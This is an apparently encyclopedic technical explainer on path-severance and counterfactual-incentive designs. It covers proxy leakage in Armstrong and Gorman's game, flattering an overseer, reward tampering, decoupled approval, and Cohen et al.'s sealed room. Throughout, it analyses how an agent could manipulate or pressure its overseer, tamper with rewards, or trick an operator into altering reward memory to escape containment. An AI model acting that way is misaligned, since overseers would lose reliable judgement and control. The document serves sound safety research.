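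Koen Holtman, who developed counterfactual planning, gives an example in which the design works. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they decline. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks it comes to like pandas so much that they click every later one. Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + … ≈ 0.97 clicks on average, while five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so an ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas. Holtman's algorithm plans as if the user's opinions were frozen. Every panda post then has a 40% chance, and the panda sequence would get only about 0.66 clicks, so the algorithm shows cats.

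The model gives 0.66 only if it predicts the clicks of someone whose opinions have not changed. Suppose the designers instead train it on logs of whole sequences and include the previous post as an input. Everyone in the logs who reached a second panda post clicked it, so the model will learn that a panda post following another always gets a click. It will then assign the sequence a value of 2, even though opinions are not among its inputs, because the previous post serves as a proxy for the changed opinion. Everitt and colleagues warn against "baking in" such effects and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get on its own. Holtman agrees that learning from one post per user would work, but points out that it leaves very little data. In practice, a company has to pool clicks from many users to model any one of them, which makes it harder to separate original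 opinions from influenced ones.

Carey and colleagues described the general problem when they first proposed the design. They wrote that having no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy, because an incentive on the proxy may lead to the same decisions.

### Armstrong and Gorman's game

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman developed this caveat into a full objection in 2021. Their example is a mobile game that earns money when players buy items. An algorithm picks each new player's first opponent, and it can pick a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, blames the weapon and buys one. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for such a scheme. To remove the incentive, the designers cut the path through the player's ranking of the items. The algorithm must now predict purchases as if the match had not changed that ranking.

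The cut works in the first version of the story. The game sells a longsword and a much more expensive sword with sparkles and sound effects, and the player knows at the start that the two are equally good. Losing to an opponent with either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy one changes how the player ranks the two. With the ranking held at its original value, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases. It therefore neither gains nor loses by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, and may still choose that opponent.

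In the second version, the flashy weapon is a mace. It is again no better than the longsword, but it handles differently. A player who loses to one starts learning to fight with it, so the match now changes two things at once.

| Match | Gameplay knowledge | Item ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent with longsword | Sword skills | Original | Longsword |
| Opponent with mace | Mace skills | Favours the mace | Mace |
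| Opponent with mace, ranking held fixed | Mace skills | Original | Never observed |

The severed objective depends on the last row, and the data contain only the first two. Two theories of how players choose weapons fit every match played so far. If players buy whatever they rank highest, the player in the last row buys the longsword, and the cut works. If they buy the weapon they have begun to learn, that player buys the mace, the predictions are the same as before the cut, and the algorithm keeps pushing the mace.

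Armstrong and Gorman trace the difficulty to the words "everything else being equal". Holding the ranking fixed has no definite meaning until someone specifies which other variables keep their new values, and a diagram with a single arrow from match to purchase leaves those variables out. Armstrong and Gorman also expect learned models to err in the harmful direction. An algorithm with no data on rankings will still find that mace matches and mace skills correlate with high spending, because that correlation includes the effect of the ranking. Adding the rankings and holding them fixed could cancel the correlation exactly, but they see no general reason why it should. It will more probably only weaken the correlation.

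Real data are messier, so the last row will sometimes occur. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is more powerful, so his ranking doesn't change, but who buys the mace because it looks good. If only people like this supply data for the last row, the algorithm will choose everyone's opponents based on how these artists buy weapons. The designers will find it hard to predict whether the resulting behaviour will be sensible or absurd.

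The objection does not apply to every cut variable. Armstrong's earlier work on indifference used a random future event that the agent could not affect. Nothing the agent influences beforehand carries information about such an event, so the event has no proxies. An overseer's opinions are a much harder case, because the agent influences them and they affect nearly everything the overseer does.

### A proxy in the report example

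Let K be the friendliness of the messages that the overseer sends after reading the report, and suppose that K = Z in every recorded case. Suppose also that the designers have collected reports with every mixture of quality and flattery, so that q and Z vary separately. (In the earlier example with two data points they did not.) The data then establish that quality adds 1 to the score, and that leniency and friendliness together add 2. They do not establish how to divide the 2. The formula

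score = q + 2(1 − w)Z + 2wK

fits every case whatever the value of w, the share of the effect that the model assigns to friendliness. When the designers set Z to 0 and leave K at its actual value, the careful report scores 1 and the flattering report scores 2w. Flattery wins once w exceeds one half. A million more cases with K = Z would fit w = 0 and w = 1 equally well.

Since the data do not determine w, the fitting method does. One common method chooses, among formulas that fit equally well, the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. This divides the effect evenly, so w = 1/2 and the two reports tie. If there are m proxies, all equal to Z, each of the m + 1 variables gets a coefficient of 2/(m + 1), and holding Z at 0 removes only one of them. Flattery keeps

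2m/(m + 1),

which is 1.33 with two proxies and 1.8 with nine. So the more traces leniency leaves in the data, the less this cut removes.

Measurement error can make things worse. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing beliefs and other psychological states among the practical obstacles to their method. Suppose the designers cut a questionnaire score that measures leniency with an error variance of 1, while friendliness tracks true leniency with an error variance of only 1/4. Leniency itself has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality in the data. Linear regression then weights each measure in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. The questionnaire gets a coefficient of 2 × 1/(1 + 1 + 4) ≈ 0.33, and friendliness gets 2 × 4/(1 + 1 + 4) ≈ 1.33. With the questionnaire score held fixed, a flattering report that raises friendliness by 1 still scores 1.33 and beats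 the careful one. In this case more data do determine the coefficients, but the cut fails at those values.

The artist has a counterpart here too. Suppose one flattered overseer in a thousand writes friendly messages but stays as strict as before. Ten thousand flattering reports then provide ten cases with K = 1 and Z = 0. If the scores of identical reports have a standard deviation of 2, the average over ten cases has a standard error of 0.63, which is large compared with a margin of 1. These ten overseers may also differ from the rest. If they admire an elegant compliment as writing and award 1.5 points for it, a model fitted to them will give flattery a severed score of 1.5, and the agent will flatter everybody. Collecting more cases would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

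### Why the proxy moves with the cut variable

What a correct cut does with K depends on the causal relation between K and Z, which the data above do not reveal.

Suppose first that leniency causes the friendly messages (A → Z → K). The severed objective holds Z at its default value, so K, which is downstream of Z, takes its default value too. A simulator must therefore calculate K from the assumed Z. If the designers instead copy the actual K from their records, they combine a strict overseer's opinions with a lenient overseer's messages, and the influence returns. This can happen even if the simulator has the right value of w. For example, if leniency raises the score only because friendly messages sway a second grader, the true value of w is 1. The correct cut then gives the flattering report 0, while copying the actual K gives it 2.

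K and Z may instead share a cause. The report's warm tone could make the overseer lenient and, separately, set the tone of the correspondence. Armstrong and Gorman's mace works like this, since one match changes both ranking and knowledge. In such cases K is not downstream of Z, so a correct cut leaves K at its actual value. Flattery then gains nothing unless K affects the score. If K does affect it, the agent still has an incentive to raise K, and the methods that raise K also raise Z. A shared cause that the agent cannot influence, such as the overseer's mood that morning, is harmless if it is the only thing that affects K, because K is then the same for every report.

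Finally, K may cause Z, as when a friendly exchange of messages softens the overseer (A → K → Z). The cut blocks K's effect on Z but not any direct effect of K on the score. K must then take its actual value on the direct path and its default value on the path through Z. That makes K a recanting witness, and outside special cases such as linear models, no experiment can determine the severed score.

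The formula in the report example is linear, so all three cases have definite answers. In the table, w is the true share of the effect that runs directly from K to the score.

| Relation | K for the flattering report under a correct cut | Severed score of the flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Z causes K | 0 | 0 |
| Z and K share a cause | 1 | 2w |
| K causes Z | 1 | 2w |

When w exceeds one half, even a perfect simulator ranks flattery first unless K is an effect of Z. The agent gains by raising K, and the change in Z is technically a side effect. Whether it is also a leak depends on why the designers cut Z. If they wanted an agent that could not profit from winning the overseer over, they drew the cut too narrowly, because friendly correspondence can do that too.

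### The exchange that followed

Tom Everitt, a co-author of the criticized design, replied that the lack of an incentive to influence a variable had never been meant to rule out an effect on it. An agent may influence a variable as a side effect of pursuing something else, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. He argued that the incentive identifies which variables the agent can use as means. His group had renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. The paper that uses the new name gives the extreme case, in which every optimal policy pushes a variable in the same direction even though the variable has no path to utility.

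Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than side effects. When the cut variable shares information with an uncut one, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the cut variable, so the method does not do what its designers intended. Everitt conceded that there might be subtleties.

The two were partly talking about different cases. Everitt's reply is enough if the simulator is exact and the designers are content for the agent to pursue every uncut variable. But if players really buy what they rank highest, and the model wrongly represents knowledge as the cause of the purchases, the algorithm favours the opponent with the mace because of that opponent's effect on the ranking, which the cut was supposed to prevent. The theorem about incentives still holds, since the model has no path through the ranking. However, the effect estimated for the path through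 knowledge is really the effect of the ranking, so the result for the player who buys the mace is the same as if the designers had cut nothing.

Holtman thought the example's diagram was incomplete. It had no direct arrow from match to purchase, which implied that an opponent could affect spending only through rankings and knowledge. But an opponent who steals everything the player owns will also cause purchases, because the player has to replace the lost items. Holtman would include the direct arrow, add gameplay knowledge as a separate node linked to the ranking, and then cut that node too. In his view, this also partly addresses the problem of rare, odd worlds, since the simulator no longer has to combine a changed K with an unchanged ranking.

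The designers can repeat this for every proxy they find, but Holtman acknowledges that each cut makes the algorithm worse at its job. He remarks that if they continued long enough, they might as well pick opponents with a random number generator. He therefore prefers to say that cutting a path "suppresses" an incentive, where others say it removes one.

The drawback appears in the report example as soon as a proxy carries some of the legitimate value. Suppose that 0.6 of the careful report's point comes from improving the overseer's understanding of the subject, and that the designers cut understanding as well because it also moves with leniency. With the careful report as the default, both reports now receive the 0.6, so the careful report's lead over a flattering report with no other advantage falls from 1 to 0.4. If friendliness is still uncut, flattery now wins once w exceeds 0.2, where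 before it needed more than 0.5. Cutting one proxy has made the agent more vulnerable to another. Designers who cut proxies should start with those like friendliness, which carry a lot of influence and little of the value the designers want.

### Stability

Even a perfect cut leaves side effects, so it is safe only if Z is also stable, meaning hard to damage by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making a user type a command such as "Delete my_repo" makes accidents less likely but does not stop an attacker. A secret password would help against both. Path severance is meant for variables that are safe from accidents but not secure against attack.

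They suggest that it may be reasonable to assume stability in systems that engineers can isolate, such as the machinery that computes a reward, and in systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. A single example can prove a system unstable, but they describe proof of stability as contingent, empirical and a matter of degree.

Proxies make the assumption harder to justify. An agent with a reason to raise K does not act at random with respect to Z, even if it has no interest in Z itself. A test in which Z survives random actions is therefore weak evidence that Z will survive an agent that optimises something correlated with it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the same content they find most interesting, given their present world-view. They call such effects *incentivised side effects* and leave them to future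 work.

A 2022 recommender experiment is an early demonstration of the problem. The cut slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Every ten steps the best recommenders replaced the worst, and the researchers made the cut in the score that decided which ones survived. They left users' loyalty uncut because they considered it legitimate to win loyalty with good service. As they had hoped, loyalty changed at about the same rate with and without the cut.

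Accurate recommendations made users' preferences drift more than random ones did, and an older method in the same experiment illustrates this. *Context swapping* moves each recommender to a different population of users at every step, so it has less opportunity to benefit from changes it has caused. At first, swapping slowed learning, and preferences drifted less. Later it improved accuracy, and they drifted more.

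The simulation supplied the true preferences directly, so no proxy could distort the calculation of the severed score. The remaining influence was a side effect, which supports Everitt's point that influence can continue without an incentive. The experiment did not test Armstrong's claim that an agent can learn to act as if the incentive were still there.

### Withheld attributes that come back

Discrimination researchers have studied a closely related problem for longer. Lenders and employers often remove race, sex or age from the inputs of a predictive model, an approach known as *fairness through unawareness*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this fails because other inputs encode the same information. That information may be in a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, or in a combination of features, such as a browsing history.

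Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, measured how much of a withheld attribute can reappear. They took survey data from five countries and a set of census records, removed attributes such as age and income, and trained a *self-organising map* on the rest. This is a grid of reference points that training pulls towards the data, so that similar people end up close together. One axis of the map still had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld attributes. Standard methods for compressing data reached at most 0.44, even when the researchers looked for the best direction in each. The map makes no predictions itself, but any predictor built on it could use that axis. An auditor who checked for proxies with one of the standard methods would have seen a much weaker trace.

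*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) shows how much of an effect can survive a partial correction. On a standard census dataset, the ratio between the rates at which the system favoured women and men was 0.078, where 1 means equality and 0.80 is a common legal threshold. Correcting every decision the audit flagged raised the ratio to 0.449. The rest of the gap remained because education and hours worked, which the audit treated as signs of merit, are correlated with sex.

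Designers who want to know which variables in a simulator are proxies for leniency could borrow a test from this field. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, looks for the values of a feature that are most revealing about group membership, because an average over all values can hide a small but telling region. An overseer's messages might say little about leniency in general while one affectionate phrase gives it away. The test measures evidence by a *Bayes factor* B, which states how many times more common a value is inside the group than outside it. If a share π of all cases belongs to the group, the share among cases with that value is

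Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ).

Suppose that 3% of overseers are lenient, and that the phrase is 100 times as common among them as among the others. Then about 76% of the overseers who use it are lenient. A designer who flagged only phrases with at least 95% lenient users would miss it, because that rule requires a Bayes factor B of about 614 when π = 0.03, but only 19 when π = 0.5. Sharma therefore sets the threshold in terms of B, so that it does not miss proxies for rare groups.

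Sharma also reports that, as Holtman predicted, deleting a proxy feature makes the model less accurate, because the feature usually carries legitimate information too. Sharma instead adds a correction to the feature that blurs its most revealing values. In tests on synthetic and public data, this kept some of the accuracy that deletion lost. But the method checks one feature at a time, and several features that each pass may still reveal the group when combined.

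The analogy with path severance is limited because a lending model only needs to infer the withheld attribute from its proxies, while an agent that exploits a proxy for leniency must be able to change the proxy. An overseer's age may predict leniency very well, but the agent's reports can't change it. Designers can therefore use high correlations to find candidate variables, but they still need to check whether the agent's actions affect them.

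### Separating the two by experiment

Designers can determine w from randomised data if they vary K while leaving Z alone. Randomising which reports overseers receive does not help, because flattery still moves Z and K together. Designers might instead toss a coin to decide whether an overseer's messages go out in a friendly or a curt template. Among overseers with the same leniency, the average difference in score between the two templates is then 2w. If friendliness has no effect of its own, the difference is zero and the simulator can drop K.

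The designers don't need to do this in every case. Suppose half of all overseers are lenient, and a coin decides K in a fraction f of cases while K = Z in the rest. The correlation between K and Z is then 1 − f, and the variance of the estimated effect of K is larger than with fully independent data by a factor of

1/(1 − (1 − f)²).

With f = 0.1, the designers need about five times as many cases. With f = 0.01 they need about 50 times as many, and with f = 0 no finite number is enough, which is Armstrong and Gorman's situation.

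In the game, the designers could give randomly chosen players a practice session with a plain mace. If practice doesn't change their rankings, these players supply the missing row of the table. But learning to use a mace may well make a player think more highly of maces. The session then changes both variables, and the experiment no longer separates them. The same happens whenever K causes Z. Comparing only the players whose rankings did not change would not solve the problem, because those players may be unusual, like the artist. The designers would also have to set the rankings at random, which they can't do because rankings are the players' own opinions.

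An imposed K may also differ from a natural one. A template changes the wording of a message but not the warmth behind it, and another grader may respond to only one of these. Some proxies are too close to the cut variable for any experiment to separate them. If "leniency" means a readiness to overlook faults, an overseer can't become lenient and still overlook nothing, so the number of faults overlooked is hardly a separate variable. In such cases, the only sensible course is to cut both.

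Randomisation also covers only the proxies that somebody thought to include. After an experiment shows that friendliness has no effect, the simulator may attribute the same 2 points to the speed of the overseer's replies, or to the agent's earlier actions if they resemble its current one.

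## Channels missing from the causal diagram and influence carried into later decisions

A causal diagram can be used to prove that an agent has no incentive to influence its overseer, but only if the diagram includes every causal effect that matters to the proof. If the designers leave out a real effect, the proof is still valid for the diagram, but the agent has an incentive that the proof appeared to rule out. Adding an effect that isn't real may make the diagram show an incentive that doesn't exist, which creates some needless work for the designers.

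### Three assumptions about the overseer's standards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose reward function can change while they work. In one of its small grid worlds, the user wants diamonds, but the program that computes the reward initially favours rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent walks past. Two squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects everything.

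Several designs prevent the agent from gaining by such tampering, for instance by having it judge future states using its current reward function. In the report example, the reward function corresponds to the overseer's marking standards. The proofs rely on three assumptions, each of which rules out an arrow in the causal diagram.

The reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions, so no arrow runs from it to a later state. Everitt and colleagues point out that it isn't private when others can see it, because the agent may then change it to convince them that the agent is inclined to cooperate. An overseer's standards are rarely private. Coworkers who notice that the overseer has begun to praise the agent may give the agent better data, which improves its next report. The agent then gains by making the overseer more lenient, even if the more lenient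 marks themselves don't count. Farquhar and colleagues allow for this arrow and hold Z at its default there too, but their simulator then has to predict what the overseer's coworkers would otherwise have done.

The reward function is *uninformative* if it doesn't help to predict the next state once the current state and the action are known. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow from the user's intended reward function to the state of the world. This assumption fails when the user's reaction to tampering reveals something useful. Suppose the agent slips a provocative claim into a report, and the overseer responds by tightening the standards on one topic. The agent learns that a client is worried about that topic and uses this knowledge in later reports. It has gained by influencing the overseer's standards, although its aim was to learn from how they changed. An agent that plans as if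 it would never see the later standards has no motive to influence them for this purpose.

The reward function is *state-based* if the reward it gives to a future state depends on that state alone. In the causal diagram, this means that no arrow runs from next month's reward function to the reward that today's function assigns to next month. Everitt and colleagues give no example that violates this condition, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the standards award a point if the overseer still approves of the report a month later. Today's standards then refer to next month's, so an agent judged only by today's standards still gains by making the overseer more lenient in the meantime. Any target for customer satisfaction or repeat business has this form.

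### Finding out what the overseer would have wanted

One design in the same paper, the *counterfactual-reward agent*, comes close to the severed objective. It maximises the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a fixed safe policy from the start. In the grid world, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent infers that the user would then have corrected the program in favour of diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by avoiding the user or stepping on the switches.

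The agent still has a reason to influence the overseer. In its diagram, every path from the overseer's actual standards to the reward runs through one of the agent's later actions, so the actual standards can matter only as evidence about the counterfactual ones. The agent gains by making that evidence more informative. This incentive is often desirable, since an agent that asks questions does better work, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it could also lead an agent to interrogate the overseer by force.

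Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the overseer, left alone, would have wanted a short report or a long one. The two are equally likely, and the agent scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, so a guess scores 0.5 on average. If a polite question gets the right answer 80% of the time, asking raises the average to 0.8. If calling the overseer every night for a week gets the right answer 95% of the time, the harassment adds another 0.15. The overseer's exhaustion doesn't lower the score, because the score uses the standards of an overseer whom nobody called. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid pressure only when it would make the overseer's answers less accurate.

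A related design treats the overseer's wishes as fixed but unknown, and everything the overseer says or does as evidence about them. The agent never observes the wishes directly, so the designers must specify how those wishes produce the evidence. A common choice is to assume that the overseer is roughly rational and pursuing the task. The agent's own model of its evidence then has no arrow for the agent's tampering, so the agent gives a "yes" obtained under pressure the same weight as one given freely.

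Another drawback of the counterfactual-reward agent is that it may ignore a real correction that the overseer would not have made under the safe policy.

### A second reviewer

Now suppose a second reviewer reads every report, and flattering this reviewer adds h points to the score. The designers don't know about this reviewer. They subtract from the score the 2 points that the overseer's leniency adds, and train the agent on the remainder. They expect the careful report to get 1 point and the flattering one 0, but the flattering report gets h, so it outscores the careful one if h exceeds 1.

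Several weak channels can do the same. With five extra reviewers worth 0.25 each, flattery gets 1.25 and wins, although none of the five would be enough alone. A designer who finds one such channel and measures its effect might reasonably consider it too small to matter.

Whether an unknown reviewer causes a leak also depends on how the designers calculate the severed score. If they estimated the effect of leniency from data in which the reviewer already took part, and the two readers always softened together, they would have found an effect of 2 + h, and subtracting it would remove the leak by luck. The leak appears if the reviewer joins later, or if the designers take the figure of 2 from the official marking scheme. An agent that trains entirely in a simulator without the reviewer never receives h.

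Designers can test for channels they haven't thought of. For a random sample of reports, they can replace the overseer's mark with a constant and compare the total scores. If the overseer is the only route from report to score, the total will be the same for every report. In the example, the flattering reports would score h higher.

### Side channels in software and buildings

As a real example of a side channel, Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of the video game *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A diagram of the game would have arrows from the buttons to the character and from the character to the score, but few people would think to draw one from the buttons to the program that keeps the score.

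*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a physical setup designed to block the influences that the causal diagram leaves out. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The agent maximises its reward for the current episode only. Whatever it causes outside the room comes too late to affect that reward, so the diagram has no path from the agent's actions to its reward through the outside world.

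Leaving out that path is justified only if information cannot leave the room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box inside a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams and cannot touch the computer. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises without authorisation, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation.

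Cohen and colleagues also assume that information travels only by vibrations, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves, that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only their body and clothes, and that the operator cannot control any emission of particles that pass through glass. The hardest problem is the solid support under the glass box, which carries vibrations. They propose cancelling most of the vibration and masking the rest with random noise, but the detailed engineering has not been worked out. They also consider neutrinos, but dismiss them because a person blocks only about one every few years.

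The most serious gap is in the computer that stores the rewards. The rewards are final by the time the door opens, but Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that they are "set in silicon, a famously mutable substrate". The agent might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that changes the reward in memory. Whether it tries depends on whether it believes the reward is the number the operator typed or the number in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram don't guarantee that the agent will behave well.

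Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent prefer models of the world that use little memory during an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model in which the outside world can affect the episode's rewards needs more memory than the true model does. They prove that, under this assumption, the agent eventually settles on harmless models with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty on memory grows. The evidence for the assumption is thin, and they call it preliminary. In a comparison of ten simulated control tasks, agents in larger environments tended to use wider neural networks, from 20 units in a task with two dimensions to 1,600 in one with 24. The theorem also does not establish when the agent becomes safe, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

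The room does not stop the agent from influencing the operator's judgement. The agent still gains from convincing answers, whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether it might threaten the operator with harm outside the room. They think such a threat would carry little weight, since the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

### What happens when the diagram is wrong

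Research on causal models in general suggests how much a missing arrow can matter. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) tested models of simulated traffic with signals, cars and pedestrians. Leaving out one effect of the signals on the cars reduced accuracy more than drawing far too many arrows did, while leaving out an effect of the signals on the pedestrians made little difference. The damage thus depends on which arrow is missing, and designers can't estimate it for an arrow they haven't thought of.

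Extra arrows are safer than missing ones in at least one setting. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) reports a test in which wrongly added arrows widened the bounds on a causal effect, but the wider bounds still contained the correct ones. Designers who are unsure about an arrow should therefore draw it and accept wider bounds.

Accurate predictions don't show that a causal diagram is right. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that someone with the wrong diagram can predict from observations as well as someone with the right one, provided that the two diagrams imply the same statistical independences. For example, "leniency causes friendly messages" and "friendly messages cause leniency" imply the same independences. Their predictions differ only when someone intervenes, such as by making a cut.

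Recent safety proofs also depend on arrows being absent from the causal diagram. *MONA*'s main theorem states that an agent trained with a short horizon has no control incentive on states after the one its action directly produces. The theorem assumes a diagram with no arrow from those later states back to the overseer's approval of the action. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before approving, that arrow exists and the theorem no longer applies.

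### Influence that has already happened

Even with a complete diagram, the severed objective covers only the effects of the agent's present and later actions. Any effect that earlier actions had on Z is already part of the situation in which the agent now chooses.

The table below illustrates this with results from Farquhar and colleagues' ice-cream example, where the long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way 10. The last column subtracts 11 for each push. This adjusted score is for evaluating the experiment, and designers would not have it in a real case.

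| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average after subtracting 11 per push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Severed | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Severed, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way, but the short way after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent's figures imply that an accidental push happens in about one run in twenty, since the two averages differ by 0.53 and 0.53/11 ≈ 0.048. Each push raises the reward from 1 to about 10, so pushes at that rate add 0.048 × 9 ≈ 0.43 to the average reward, which accounts for its rise from 1 to 1.43.

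After an accidental push, the designers fix the person's position at "in the river", so the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because avoiding the short way would not undo the harm. An agent that still acted as if the person were on the path would average only about 0.5 on the yardstick, because it would be penalized for its accidents without gaining the benefit of the short way.

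Unlike the person in the river, the overseer meets the agent repeatedly. If one unlucky report makes the overseer permanently lenient, the agent benefits on every later report. And if a lenient overseer no longer notices quality, an agent that prefers to avoid the effort of careful work will stop doing it, just as the severed agent takes the short route once it is open.

### Small shifts that add up

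Resetting the baseline to the current state at every decision can also bring back the incentive to influence the overseer. Suppose each flattering report permanently raises the overseer's leniency by 0.02, and the designers score each report with leniency held at its level just before the overseer read it. No report benefits from its own flattery, but each flattering report raises the baseline for every later report by 0.02, which adds 0.04 points to each later report's score.

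If the designers add up the scores over a run of T reports and train the agent on the total, flattering in the first report costs 1 point of quality and earns

0.04 × (T − 1)

points later. This exceeds 1 once T reaches 27. In a run of 100 reports, the first flattering report earns 3.96 points, and the agent learns to flatter early and work carefully later.

The mistake is to cut the influence on each score separately and then add the results. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by also holding leniency at its default in all later rewards when they evaluate the first report. Context swapping has a similar weakness, because it returns recommenders to the same populations of users after a number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues note that swapping therefore weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, since a recommender can still benefit from users it has already changed.

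Side effects accumulate even when the objective is correct. Suppose each careful report also raises leniency by 0.02 because the overseer comes to trust the agent. After 50 reports, leniency would rise from 0 to 1. If the baseline resets after each report, a check against it would show a shift of only 0.02 each time.

### Anchoring to the starting state

The designers can instead score every report as the overseer would have scored it at the start of the run. Past flattery then doesn't raise the agent's score, so the agent no longer has an incentive to flatter in the first report, however long the run is. The overseer can still change, as the drift in the recommender experiment by Farquhar and colleagues showed.

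The drawback of anchoring is that overseers also change for good reasons. Suppose leniency has risen from 0 to 1 over a year. The agent's reports caused 0.6 of the rise, and a new marking policy that management adopted for its own reasons caused the other 0.4. The designers have three candidates for the assumed value.

| Reference point | Assumed leniency | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer now | 1.0 | Keeps the agent's past influence |
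| The overseer at the start | 0 | Ignores the new policy |
| The start, run forward under the default policy | 0.4 | Needs a simulator that stays accurate for a year |

The choice affects the ranking of reports if leniency changes which faults the overseer marks down.

Researchers who work on side effects have faced the same choice. They penalise an agent for the difference between the actual state and a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found a problem with each simple baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is an irreversible change. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back to break,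 as the vase would have done without the agent. Restarting the comparison at each step avoided both problems but missed delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues still recommended this approach, with a forward simulation to catch those effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended running the baseline from the start instead of restarting it at each step. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. With a baseline that restarts at each step, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close it. With a baseline that runs from the start, the vase is still intact in the comparison,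 so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

Only part of this applies to path severance. An agent trained this way isn't penalized for a difference, so it has no reason to take the sushi or put back the vase. But the door example does apply, because resetting the baseline also makes the agent's earlier influence on the overseer part of the normal course of events.

No reference point is likely to suit every case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what an AI system should optimise when it can change people's preferences. It concludes that each one either could allow undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

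Designers with many overseers could keep some of them away from the agent and use their average leniency as the reference. In the example, this group would have seen the new marking policy but not the agent's reports, so its leniency would have risen by 0.4. The designers could measure that rise without a simulator. The method fails if the group picks up its standards from colleagues who do read the agent's reports.

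## Cutting the path in the reward: feedback on actions that were not taken

Unlike most of the methods described so far, *decoupled approval* does not need an estimate of how an action would have scored if it had not influenced the overseer. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that independently draws two actions from its policy at every step. It takes the first and asks the overseer about the second. Training uses only the overseer's answer and credits it to the second action. The first action may still sway the overseer, but any benefit goes to the second, whatever it happens to be.

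The overseer rates how good the queried action would be, including its long-term consequences. Training can therefore be myopic, giving each action credit for its own rating but not for anything later.

Uesato and colleagues compare the idea with a stricter procedure, in which a person rates every proposed action before the agent carries it out. A proposed action can't corrupt its own rating because it hasn't been taken yet, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. With two independent draws, the agent can act immediately and the overseer can answer later.

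### The update and why a constant bonus cancels

Write π(k) for the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, picks action k in the current situation. The agent draws an action a to take and a query k to ask about, both from π. The overseer's true approval of the query is δ(k), but the agent receives δ(k) + c, where c is the *corruption*, meaning whatever the action a has done to the rating. The parameters then change by

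θ ← θ + α(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k),

where α is a small step size and ∇log π(k) is the direction in parameter space that makes k more likely. Statisticians call ∇log π(k) the *score function*, which has nothing to do with the agent's score. If the agent always asked about the action it took, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method with approval as the reward.

Some assumption about c is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that if the corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in the worst case. In its example, a robot receives high reward for standing in the shower, but it cannot tell whether that reward, or any other, is false. Uesato and colleagues assume that c may depend on the action taken but is the same for every query, as when pressing a button adds ten points to all ratings.

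The proof is short. Since a and k are independent, so are c and k, and the expected update (leaving out α) splits into two parts:

E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c]·E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is zero, because

E[∇log π(k)] = Σ_k π(k)·∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇Σ_k π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always sum to 1, so no change in the parameters can make every action more likely at once. A bonus that all queries share therefore leaves the expected update the same as it would be with an uncorrupted overseer.

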